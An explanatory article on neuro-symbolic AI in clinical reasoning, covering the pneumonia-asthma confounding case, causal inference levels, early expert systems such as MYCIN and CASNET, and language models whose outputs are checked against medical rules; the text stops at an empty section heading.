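# Neuro-symbolic AI for clinical reasoning: language models, causal knowledge and whether explanations help clinicians

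## What these systems combine and what a clinical explanation has to do

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic systems, which apply knowledge that a person can read, such as rules or a chart of how diseases and symptoms relate. In medicine, researchers have built such systems to read X-rays, extract diagnoses from cancer notes, monitor hospital patients and hold conversations about symptoms. The usual argument for the extra engineering is that doctors can follow the symbolic part, which gives them explanations that a neural network alone cannot.

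### The parts

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained a small one to estimate whether a patient with pneumonia would die in hospital. It took 63 inputs per patient (age, heart rate, blood tests, X-ray findings), passed weighted sums of them through eight intermediate units, and turned the results into one number between 0 and 1. Training went through the records of 9,847 past patients 20,000 times, adjusting about 600 weights to bring the output closer to what had happened. No single weight corresponds to a medical statement. Cooper and colleagues noted that it is hard to see what such a network has learned, or to add medical expertise missing from the data.

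A large language model is a very large neural network trained on text to produce text. It can process free-text clinical notes, which a rule cannot, and answer in prose.

The symbolic component contains explicit knowledge, such as if-then rules. The same pneumonia project also used a program that searched patient records for such rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives one that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. Any doctor can read that rule and object to it, but the rule-based models that Cooper and colleagues tested had 204 rules on average, too many to take in at a glance. Symbolic knowledge can also take the form of an ontology, which is an organised vocabulary of concepts and their relations (SNOMED CT is the main one in medicine),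 or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as concepts joined by labelled links.

Those rules came from data, but clinicians can also write the knowledge themselves. In *Beyond Black-Box AI*, a review of AI in dementia care, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise current neuro-symbolic work for still relying on data-driven knowledge integration, in which developers obtain knowledge automatically from records, literature or existing terminologies, and clinicians do not set its causal structure. The reviewers favour keeping a human in the loop, with clinicians supplying and correcting the causal knowledge.

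### What counts as neuro-symbolic

*Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, a July 2026 white paper by Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, illustrates the combination with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. A neural network classifies a chest X-ray as diseased or healthy. It is paired with a rule that an enlarged heart (A) and an obscured diaphragm (B) together indicate pleural effusion (C), written (A and B) → C. A radiologist can check the rule against good medical practice and step in where the system departs from it. The arrow means that the diagnosis can be inferred from the signs. It does not mean that an obscured diaphragm causes the fluid, because the fluid obscures the diaphragm on the X-ray.

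Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues leave open which systems count as neuro-symbolic. They don't settle whether the learning part must be a neural network or could be a program that learns logical rules, or whether the reasoning must follow strict logic. They also leave open whether a language model qualifies if it looks up facts in a knowledge graph before answering, or is already neuro-symbolic because words are symbols. Thirty-four specialists discussed much the same questions at a seminar in Germany in July 2025, and *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the boundaries "remain contested".

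De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, take the strict side. For them a neuro-symbolic model needs a logic and a belief function, and inference means adding up belief over the situations that the logic allows. With simple true-or-false statements this comes to

F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω), summed over every ω,

where φ is the rule, ω is one complete way of marking the statements true or false, l is 1 if the rule holds in that situation and 0 if it fails, and b is the probability that the network gives the situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network puts 0.9 on an enlarged heart, 0.8 on an obscured diaphragm and only 0.3 on effusion, and treat the three as independent. The effusion rule fails in one situation out of eight, where A and B are true and C is false, and that situation has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. So F is 0.496. By the network's own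 readings the rule is as likely broken as kept, and a radiologist has a reason to look at the film again.

The white paper uses a much broader definition. One of its success stories is a toxicity predictor that its developers first trained on a chemical ontology, but after training only the weights remain, with no ontology to read. Another is a cancer model whose "knowledge component" is a graph of which patches of tissue lie near each other, and it is hard to see what medical knowledge a doctor could consult in it. Hitzler and colleagues give a practical reason to care where a system keeps its knowledge. In a self-driving car, building a safety rule into the training penalty makes violations rarer, while a final reasoning layer that enforces the rule can guarantee compliance. Something similar holds for explanations, since a doctor can only inspect knowledge that the system still uses when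 it processes the patient's data. For clinical purposes, then, the most useful definition is a system that combines a trained neural network with explicit knowledge used while the system runs. This includes a language model whose answers pass through medical rules and excludes the toxicity predictor.

### Why a number may not be enough

Kang and colleagues picture a doctor who sees a patient with memory problems and receives a single output, an 85% risk of conversion to Alzheimer's disease. Depression, undiagnosed sleep apnoea and heavy drinking that the patient has not mentioned can all mimic dementia. The doctor cannot tell from the figure whether one of these is the cause, or whether to start a drug or order a confirmatory scan. The doctor will still have to defend the decision to the patient and to colleagues, and possibly in court.

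Others think this asks too much. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that accuracy is usually reason enough to act for today's patient. Citrus fruit was used to prevent scurvy, and doctors prescribed aspirin, before anyone knew why they worked. They think causal explanation mainly helps future patients, by improving the science. But they insist that doctors know what a system predicts. For example, one review found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury among algorithms that predict it, so a doctor who reads "high risk of acute kidney injury" may not know which condition the software means or what to do about it.

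This is a real objection, and it is hard to answer partly because advocates of explanation promise several benefits at once. An explanation might improve clinicians' understanding, meaning their ability to predict what the system will do on a changed case and to recognise when it is wrong. It might raise their trust, meaning their willingness to rely on the system. Or it might make their decisions more accurate. A doctor can trust a system without understanding it, and more trust does harm when the advice is bad (accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance). A doctor can also understand a tool well enough to see that it is useless for frail patients, ignore it for them, and make the same decisions as before.

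Fluent reasoning does not by itself lead to better decisions either. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and others, in which doctors working on written cases diagnosed no more accurately with GPT-4 than with their usual resources. Today's language models are far stronger, so the trial is weak evidence about them. The review concludes that developers should judge clinical AI by how well clinicians understand it, how well it fits their daily work and how it affects patient outcomes, as well as by its accuracy, and measuring understanding is itself a research problem.

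### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. Explanations often have one without the other.

Many explanations of neural networks are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features according to their average marginal contribution. Kang and colleagues warn that heat maps and feature weights of this kind can give doctors plausible but misleading rationales. Language models can also give misleading explanations. When asked for a chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps along with its answer, but Sim and Chen (2025) note in their review of medical language models, *Critique of impure reason*, that some of these steps can be wrong. They distinguish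 the reasoning outcome (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the logic leading to it) and find that most evaluations look only at the outcome. The steps in a chain-of-thought are themselves generated text, so they are not guaranteed to be the ones that produced the answer, even though they read like a record of reasoning behaviour.

A reasoning trace, the recorded rules and facts by which a symbolic component reached its conclusion, is a more faithful explanation. If the software concluded "pleural effusion" by applying (A and B) → C, the trace accurately records that step. But a neural network may have decided that the heart was enlarged, and the trace does not cover how. A readable imitation of the network is a weaker explanation than a trace. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, a method that fits a decision tree around one patient's history to mimic a neural network that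 predicts diagnoses. Its fidelity score reached 0.89 with help from a medical ontology. That score measures agreement with the network's outputs, but the tree can reach the same output by different reasoning.

An explanation can also be faithful and sound absurd. The standard example comes from the pneumonia project.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their records covered 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on these records, and their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. But on one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program had produced a rule that contradicted what doctors would expect, which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

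Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain the pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Models trained on the records therefore treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. A hospital that used such a model to decide on admissions would be more likely to send home the patients who most needed hospital care.

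Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The team still rejected the networks because they might have learned harmful patterns that nobody had spotted. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and the network might have classified them as low risk. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but it knew ways to repair that. With logistic regression, the researchers could change the weight on asthma by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on the same patients. It adds up a readable curve for each variable and for a few pairs of variables. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it also learned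 the asthma pattern, but as a curve that an expert could delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the researchers suspected that aggressive care was again the cause.

The evidence for the story is less solid than its fame would suggest. The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 list asthma as a variable but do not report the rule. Caruana worked on the project, and in a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors say only that the pattern was "probably" real and that prompt admission probably explained it. Slides for a talk, Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. None of the 46 clinical variables recorded what treatment a patient went on to receive, so those data could not settle the matter. Something besides admission may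 also be at work. Among 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports 28-day mortality of 21.6% with stable asthma and 34.4% without asthma, and all of these patients were already in intensive care. (Hospitals that admit asthmatic patients sooner would also end up with milder asthmatic cases in their units, which could produce the same gap.)

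### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A causal graph lets other people check the doctors' guess. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, usually without loops. This one has three variables, with an arrow from asthma to death because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Another arrow runs from asthma to intensive care, and a third from intensive care to death because the care saves lives. A model given data only on asthma and death captures the combined effect of the two routes from asthma to death.

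The figures below are invented to show how the mixing works.

| Group | Patients | Share who die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 180 | 8% | 14.4 |
| Asthma, no intensive care | 20 | 30% | 6.0 |
| No asthma, intensive care | 160 | 5% | 8.0 |
| No asthma, no intensive care | 640 | 12% | 76.8 |

On average, 20.4 of the 200 patients with asthma die (10.2%), as do 84.8 of the 800 others (10.6%). This makes asthma look slightly protective, even though the death rates without intensive care are 30% for patients with asthma and 12% for the others.

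Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018). The lowest is association, written P(Y|X), which is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed. P(death | asthma) is 10.2%, a correct forecast for patients with asthma as long as hospitals keep treating them as they do now. The pleural effusion rule is also at this level because it concerns what a sign indicates about a disease.

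The next level is intervention, written P(Y|do(X)), in which someone sets X from outside and overrides its natural causes (*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). In the graph, this means deleting the arrow from asthma to intensive care. The risk of death for asthmatic patients kept out of intensive care is then 30%, which is much closer to what a doctor needs to know before sending someone home. More generally, *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) notes that treatment decisions require the risk under each option, such as the risk if doctors do not start treatment.

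Observing and intervening also give different answers for the whole hospital. Among the 660 patients who did not get intensive care, 82.8 die, so P(death | no intensive care) is 12.5%. But 640 of those 660 have no asthma. If the hospital closed its unit to everyone, the death rate would be the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of all patients, which is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 12% = 15.6%. In symbols, P(Y|do(x)) = Σ P(Y|x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z, here asthma and no asthma.

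All this assumes that, among patients with asthma and among patients without, the choice of care did not depend on how ill the patient was. Otherwise, the 20 untreated asthmatic patients cannot stand in for the 180 treated ones. This assumption seldom holds in real hospitals. If doctors withheld intensive care only from the mildest asthmatic cases, the true risk without it would be above 30%; if the 20 were too frail to benefit, it could be lower. *From algorithms to action* (2022) calls the requirement unconfoundedness and notes that meeting it takes data on every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. A randomised trial would avoid the problem, but Cooper and colleagues thought it unethical to send severely ill patients home at random. They assumed instead that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which the doctors' account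 of asthma puts in doubt.

Counterfactual questions are at the top level. They concern what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. Suppose an asthmatic woman received intensive care and lived. Would she have died without it? Even if the assumption holds, the table gives only a range for the probability. Of every 100 asthmatic patients in intensive care, 92 live, and 30 would have died without it. If the 8 who die are all among those 30, intensive care saved 22 of the 92 survivors, or 24%. If none of them are, and the 8 died because of intensive care itself, it saved 30 of the 92, or 33%. Narrowing this range takes further assumptions. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states that counterfactuals generally require a fully specified causal model, including its mechanisms. Doctors make counterfactual claims every day, such as "She survived because we admitted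 her."

Neither better prediction nor a more faithful account of how they worked would have fixed the Pittsburgh models. A SHAP chart for a network that had learned the pattern would have shown asthma lowering the risk, which is true of the network but dangerous as a guide to admissions. The missing causal links could not be learned from the data either. Two of the eight methods learned Bayesian networks, which are directed graphs with a probability table for each variable given its parents, and Cooper and colleagues noted that different graphs can fit the same records equally well. The choice among such graphs makes no difference when predicting deaths, but it can when predicting the effect of a treatment. Doctors at a project meeting supplied the link from asthma to intensive care. They had a rule they could read and knew enough about admissions to guess where it came from.

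## MYCIN and its successors: explanations from knowledge written by experts

About twenty years before the asthma rule turned up in Pittsburgh, developers of medical software encountered rules from doctors that had no recorded reasons. Their programs, the first medical expert systems, had no neural network, and every step was symbolic and open to inspection. That makes them a good test of how much a symbolic component can explain on its own.

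### Reciting the rules

MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. Medical experts supplied its if-then rules. Rule 037, for instance, applies when the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. In that case, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", scored at 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

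MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude an identity. One of these, Rule 003, required the organism's family, so finding the family became a new goal, which led to Rule 037. The first three conditions of Rule 037 were already settled. No rule could settle the fourth, so MYCIN displayed a question asking whether the infection was hospital-acquired.

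When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces such a session. MYCIN printed Rule 037 in English, listing the three settled conditions separately from the open one. A second WHY moved one step up the chain of rules, to Rule 003 and the organism's identity, and HOW moved down it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the oxygen condition, it cited Rule 027, which had given 0.8 to "with or without oxygen" and 0.2 to "only without". When the doctor asked the same about the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question where the doctor had entered the result.

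MYCIN could do this because it stored each goal, the rules it had tried and the condition that had made any rule fail. It could also use that record to answer questions about conclusions it had not drawn. If a doctor asked whether it had considered steroids, it could name the rule that would have used them and explain that an earlier answer had ruled them out.

MYCIN's explanations were about as faithful to its reasoning as explanations can be, because MYCIN translated the rules it had run into English. Its descriptions of how it chose its next step were less reliable. Programmers wrote the routines that produced them separately from the code that made the choice, so changing one without the other would have made the description wrong. Current systems that check a language model's answers against medical rules can offer the same kind of trace for the rule checking, though a doctor may not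 learn much from it.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and within months was puzzled by one of its simplest rules: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). MYCIN could not help because it could only print the rule.

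The missing reason is a chain of causes. Tetracycline settles in a young child's growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. People do not want black teeth, so doctors avoid the drug. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey points out that tetracycline will not kill the child, but the infection might. A doctor who knows the chain, and not just the rule, can therefore break the rule to save the child's life.

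The reason was missing because physicians do not normally think it through, not because anyone was careless. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly were not describing steps they normally took. The chemistry is the same for every child, so a doctor does not need to go through it each time. This is a problem for any project that collects knowledge from clinicians, because asking experts what they do can yield correct rules without the reasons behind them.

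Other parts of the rules were also hard to explain. One rule linked alcoholism to particular causes of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Only the last of its five conditions, that the patient is an alcoholic, was evidence about the bacteria. The first three set the context, and the fourth, that the patient is over 17, spared the doctor a needless question about a child's drinking, but the format made all five look alike. MYCIN also tried its rules in the order in which developers had entered them, so there was often no medical reason why it asked about one thing before another. The scores in the causal rules generally combined how likely a bacterium was with how important it was to consider treating it, so a doctor who read 0.4 next to *E. coli* could not separate the two.

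Clancey's replacement, NEOMYCIN, separated these ingredients. It stored diseases in an explicit hierarchy and labelled the relations between facts, for example that one is a cause or a subtype of another. Separate, general strategy rules set the order of work. One rule pursued the common causes of whatever disease was under consideration, and a later rule pursued the unusual ones. For bacterial meningitis, this led the program to ask whether the patient's defences were weakened before it asked about a particular blood count, as a doctor would. A reader could now see the purpose of a question. The conversion took many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, because they had not recorded the intentions behind them.

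NEOMYCIN did much less to solve the tetracycline problem. Clancey surveyed knowledge-based programs, including NEOMYCIN, and found that none contained the causal models that justified their rules. He did write a demonstration program for 40 of the meningitis rules that linked each rule to a step in a general account of infection: an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholic patients can breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria to the lungs, and that their resistance is low.

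The causal account is a better explanation for a student than a recited rule because it shows why the rule is sound medicine, but it is less faithful than the trace to how MYCIN reached its conclusion. MYCIN never worked through the steps of infection, and Clancey thought it shouldn't, because a doctor usually cannot observe how the bacteria got in and infers it after making the diagnosis. A causal account can also be satisfying but false. Clancey notes that medical students remembered that bacterial meningitis lowers the sugar in spinal fluid by picturing the bacteria eating it, an explanation that research had since discredited.

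Ten years later he had moved further from the idea that each rule has one correct justification. He now thought that people could give any number of justifications for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that the useful thing to record was what had been wrong with the previous version. If he could start again, he wrote, he would give MYCIN to medical students, show them cases it handled well, and then challenge them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and explain why. That exercise would train clinicians' understanding directly, which typing WHY does not do.

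### Glaucoma as a network of causes

A group at Rutgers University instead built causal knowledge into its program, CASNET, which gave advice on glaucoma, a group of eye diseases that can destroy the optic nerve, usually with raised pressure in the eye. Kulikowski and Weiss (1982), in *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation*, describe its three layers. The bottom layer contains findings, such as a pressure reading. The middle layer contains abnormal states inside the eye, joined by causal links of varying strength. For example, raised pressure "usually" causes hollowing of the optic nerve head. The top layer contains diseases, which CASNET defined mainly as paths through the middle layer. The program used the findings to score each state, marked it as confirmed, denied or undetermined, and then looked for diseases that fitted the pattern of states.

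At a glaucoma symposium in 1976, the chairman, Douglas Anderson, presented an 87-year-old man with an acute attack in his right eye. The pressure was 33 in that eye and 11 in the left, and the front chamber, between the cornea and the iris, was shallower in the right eye. One panel expert argued that a difference in chamber depth, together with a closed drainage angle, should raise the possibility of ciliary block, in which the lens moves forward and closes off the eye's drainage. Anderson had been sure the computer would miss it, but CASNET's printout gave angle-closure glaucoma with a possible ciliary block mechanism. It also pointed out the difference between the drainage angles of the two eyes and listed other things that might have narrowed the right one, including a dislocated lens and a tumour. MYCIN could show which rules had fired, whereas CASNET could describe what might be going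 wrong inside the patient's eye, including over several visits as the disease progressed or a drug stopped working.

The same printout also contained a mistake. It recommended the usual drugs, which constrict the pupil, but its explanation listed ciliary block among the mechanisms, and ciliary block calls for drugs that widen the pupil. An ophthalmologist who read both the recommendation and the explanation could see the conflict. The developers then added a line recommending drugs that widen the pupil if ciliary block turned out to be present.

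CASNET relied less on its causal arrows than the printout might suggest. In *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981) complained that its main reasoning consisted of passing numerical weights between neighbouring states. It took treatments from lists that experts had ranked in advance for each diagnosis, adjusted by further weights for the individual patient. So CASNET did not use the arrows to calculate what would happen if a doctor intervened, which is what a causal graph is most valuable for.

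It still gave good advice. The collaborating specialists judged its conclusions reasonable in about 75% of the difficult cases they gave it. At a conference exhibit in 1976, 44 eye doctors rated its competence, and 77% chose "expert" or "very competent", while two called it inadequate. In a later test in Japan, it substantially agreed with a local specialist on 11 of 12 complex cases. Some of the raters had helped to build the program, and they all rated its advice, not whether its causal account helped anyone.

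CASNET's developers chose glaucoma because its mechanisms were well understood, it was almost entirely confined to one organ, and it had few tests and treatments. Even so, the model grew to more than 100 states and 400 tests. Specialists at several American universities entered cases over a shared computer network and met periodically to compare opinions. Kulikowski and Weiss admit that keeping the knowledge accurate and current took a lot of time from both the experts and the computer scientists. Every correction could also make a previously correct diagnosis wrong. In EXPERT, the successor to CASNET, they dealt with this by rerunning the stored cases after each change and listing the conclusions that had changed. EXPERT also let doctors write rules that went straight from findings to a diagnosis, since experts often express their knowledge that way. These rules were easier to collect, but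 they could again leave out the mechanism. Teams that build causal networks with clinicians today face much the same trade-off.

### Explaining part of a symptom

Focusing on glaucoma also let CASNET avoid a problem that most of the early programs handled badly, that many patients have more than one disorder, according to a later review, *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*. Patil and his colleagues at MIT and Tufts built ABEL for disturbances of the body's salts and acidity, where several causes often act at once.

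Diarrhoea lowers the potassium in the blood because the fluid lost contains 30 to 40 units of potassium per litre, against 4 to 5 in blood plasma. If a patient with diarrhoea has also been vomiting but has not mentioned it, their potassium can be lower than the diarrhoea accounts for. Patil (1981), in *Causal Representation of Patient Illness for Electrolyte and Acid-Base Diagnosis*, describes how two earlier programs mishandled such a case. INTERNIST-I attributed all of the low potassium to diarrhoea and so did not count it as evidence of vomiting. PIP attributed all of it to diarrhoea and also counted all of it as evidence of vomiting.

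ABEL instead divided a finding among its causes. Its causal links related the severity of a cause to the severity of its effect, so that more severe diarrhoea produced a larger fall in potassium. As an invented example, suppose diarrhoea like this patient's should lower potassium from 4.5 to 3.5, but the laboratory reports 2.5. Diarrhoea explains only one unit of the two-unit fall, so the program looks for a second cause to account for the rest. The doctor then has a reason to ask about vomiting and an estimate of how much of the fall it would need to explain. A MYCIN rule with "low potassium" among its conditions cannot divide the fall in this way, because the condition is either met or not.

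ABEL also held its causal knowledge at five levels of detail. At the top, an arrow ran directly from diarrhoea to dehydration. Lower down, diarrhoea caused a loss of fluid from the bowel, and lower still the program broke that loss into water, sodium and other salts, whose combined effect was dehydration. This partly answers Clancey's worry that a causal explanation has no natural stopping point, because a program can give a busy clinician the top level and a student a deeper one.

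ABEL needed a great deal of physiological knowledge. Each link needed its own account of how severity, duration and the patient's circumstances changed the effect, and the levels had to agree with one another. The kidney and salt chemistry was well understood, but many of the diseases that disturb it were not. In *Modeling Knowledge of the Patient in Acid-Base and Electrolyte Disorders* (1982), the team reported that much of the diagnostic program was unfinished and that its work on treatment was preliminary. ABEL could produce English explanations with techniques borrowed from another program, but research on explanation was not an immediate goal. The papers report no trial with doctors.

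### An experiment in anaesthesia

When Teach and Shortliffe asked physicians in 1981 what they would need before using such a program, the most prominent requirement was that it could explain its advice. Testing whether explanations actually help took longer. Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, ran a small experiment with a program called INSITE, which explains the conclusions of Bayesian networks. (This is the same Cooper who later compared the pneumonia models.)

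INSITE was applied to ALARM, an existing network of 37 variables that estimates the probabilities of various emergencies from a patient's monitor readings during surgery. INSITE analyses the network's own links and probabilities. It shows which readings raise or lower the probability of a diagnosis, which one matters most, and the chain of links through which a reading affects that probability.

Six anaesthesia residents and seven final-year medical students each worked through ten written cases. For each case they listed possible diagnoses and said what they would do next, then used the computer and answered again. In half of the cases they saw only ALARM's probabilities, and in the other half they could also ask INSITE for explanations. There were 65 assessments in each condition. The cases were matched for difficulty and the order was randomised. This is a good comparison because the advice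 was the same in both conditions and only the explanation differed. An anaesthetist who had worked on neither program judged the diagnoses.

| What changed after using the computer | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| The person added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 | below 0.05, for both confidence rows together |
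| Planned actions became less confident | 10 | 4 | as above |
| The person rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |

The gain in accuracy came mostly from preventing new mistakes. Explanations did little to correct mistakes people had already made, since the share of wrong items on the list shrank in 16 assessments with explanations and 13 without. Confidence rose when measured by the anaesthetist's reading of the planned actions, but a simpler four-step scale of the same actions showed no significant difference. People found the presentation clearer with explanations, but not the advice more helpful.

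Suermondt and Cooper also report that explanations made people more critical of ALARM, perhaps because they could see how many possibilities the network left out. This matters because clinicians need explanations that both raise confidence and expose a model's limits, but the evidence is weak. Suermondt and Cooper call the result statistically significant at p = 0.10, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The accuracy results are also weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Those values match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests on the same counts give about 0.03 and 0.06. The tests also treat the 130 assessments as independent, although each person contributed ten of them.

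The larger limitation is that ALARM was right every time. The researchers chose only cases it got right, to avoid misleading anyone, so participants could become more accurate just by agreeing more with the computer. The results therefore can't show whether the explanations helped people to reason or merely persuaded them. Suermondt and Cooper described the work as a pilot, and the first question they left for later studies was whether explanations of a wrong conclusion would help users to reject it or give them false confidence in it. They also wondered whether clinicians in ordinary practice would ask for explanations or simply take the computer's conclusions for granted.

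## Language models whose answers are checked by medical rules

MYCIN could not read a patient's notes, so a doctor had to type in every finding. Language models can read a scan report or a discharge letter, but they sometimes make false statements that sound right, called hallucinations. Many groups have therefore combined language models with medical rules or knowledge graphs. The language model processes the free text, and the rules or graph control its output to varying degrees.

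### Four designs

*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of such systems, selected from 3,166 search results. It includes only systems whose symbolic component was active while the system ran, and sorts them into four designs by "symbolic authority", meaning how far the explicit knowledge can constrain or overrule the language model.

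| Design | What the system computes | What can reject the model's output | Median gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Parse(N(x)) | Nothing | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | N(x ⊕ R) | Nothing | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | N(x ⊕ Retrieve(x, K)) | Nothing | 26% |
| Iterative validation | an answer z with C(z) = 1 | The rule check | 40% |

Here x is the patient's data, N is the language model, R is a set of rules, K is the stored knowledge and ⊕ means "together with". C(z) is 1 if the answer z obeys the rules and 0 if it breaks one.

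With structured output, the language model turns free text into a fixed format, and other software processes the result without checking it. One team used a small model this way to extract chemotherapy side effects from text and load them into a knowledge graph. With rule-guided generation, developers write the rules into the model's instructions or use them to filter what it reads. For example, *Ensuring Inferential Reliability in Clinical LLMs* (2026) describes a system that gives Google's Gemini 3.5 the inference rules of a formal proof system and instructs it to reason within them. A model usually follows such instructions, but nothing prevents it from breaking them.

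In knowledge retrieval, software looks up relevant facts, usually in a knowledge graph, and adds them to the question before the model answers. The model's answer can still fail to reflect them. Iterative validation is the only method that lets the rules reject an answer.

### The validation loop

Suppose a doctor wants to know how severe a patient's gallbladder inflammation is. The rules used to check the language model's answer come from a guideline under which the inflammation counts as at least moderate when the white blood cell count is above 18,000.

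1. The language model reads the notes and drafts an answer: "white cell count 19,200, mild disease".
2. The checking software compares the draft with the rules, finds that 19,200 rules out "mild", and records the violation.
3. The system sends the notes back to the model with the list of violations, and the model drafts again: "moderate disease".
4. The software checks the new draft and releases it if it passes. If the drafts keep failing until the system reaches a set limit, it abstains, which means it gives no answer and leaves the case to a person.

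Abstaining is safer than giving a confident wrong answer, but it makes accuracy figures harder to interpret. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tested a similar system on 1,100 medical calculations. The language model extracts the patient's values twice, and the system withholds its answer if the two extractions differ. With DeepSeek, the system answered 66.6% of the questions and got 95.2% of those right, or 63.5% of all questions. DeepSeek on its own, working from the source text, got 85.5% right. Sending it only the questions the system left unanswered brought the combined total to 90.4%.

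A hospital that saw only the 95.2% figure would not know that a third of its questions would go unanswered. Gorenshtein and colleagues complain that the studies they reviewed are inconsistent in reporting rule violations, abstentions and handovers to people.

### Sleep apnoea

*Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ProCDS, a system that identifies patients at high risk of obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. ProCDS has one of the best scores in the review.

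Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, reads the diagnostic protocol and the patient's record and writes out rules and facts, such as the patient's body mass index. A second pass adds what the first one missed. The model then translates the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for if-then rules. A Prolog engine works backwards from the diagnosis, as MYCIN did, and backtracks when a line of inference fails. If the engine hits an error, the language model revises the rules and facts, and the engine runs again.

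This is less strict than the loop above. The engine reports an error when the program fails, not when an answer is medically wrong, and the language model may respond by changing the rules. A hospital that wanted to use the rules as a fixed standard would have to lock them.

On 1,797 patients from a hospital in Shanghai, ProCDS was 99.5% accurate, against 82.6% for GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought. GPT-3.5 was a weak baseline. It did better without chain-of-thought (85.2%), and BERT, a much smaller and older language model trained for the task, scored 92.2%. Putting GPT-3.5 inside ProCDS raised its accuracy to 99.6%, so the rules clearly helped that model. How much they helped Llama 3 is unknown, because the published paper doesn't test it alone, although a reviewer of Tan and colleagues' conference submission suggested doing so.

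The bigger problem is the test's correct answers. Tan and colleagues drew up 14 rules, which experts validated, and classed patients as high-risk if at least three applied. Those classes appear to be the correct answers, and the team describes no sleep study or other independent diagnosis behind them. If so, ProCDS had to find the relevant values, apply the rules and check whether at least three were met, and any program that did this without error would score 100%. The result is decent evidence that a language model can turn these records into facts, but very little evidence of how well the system detects sleep apnoea.

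When records were complete, the retry step raised Llama 3's accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.5%. It helped more when the team deleted two items from the records of a random tenth of the patients, raising accuracy from 84.9% to 91.4%. Deleting data for a tenth of patients should not lower accuracy by 14.5 points, so either the deletions went further than the team describes or something else changed between the runs. The language model also fills gaps at this step, so a doctor would want to know whether a missing fact came from elsewhere in the record or the model made it up.

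### Prostate scan reports

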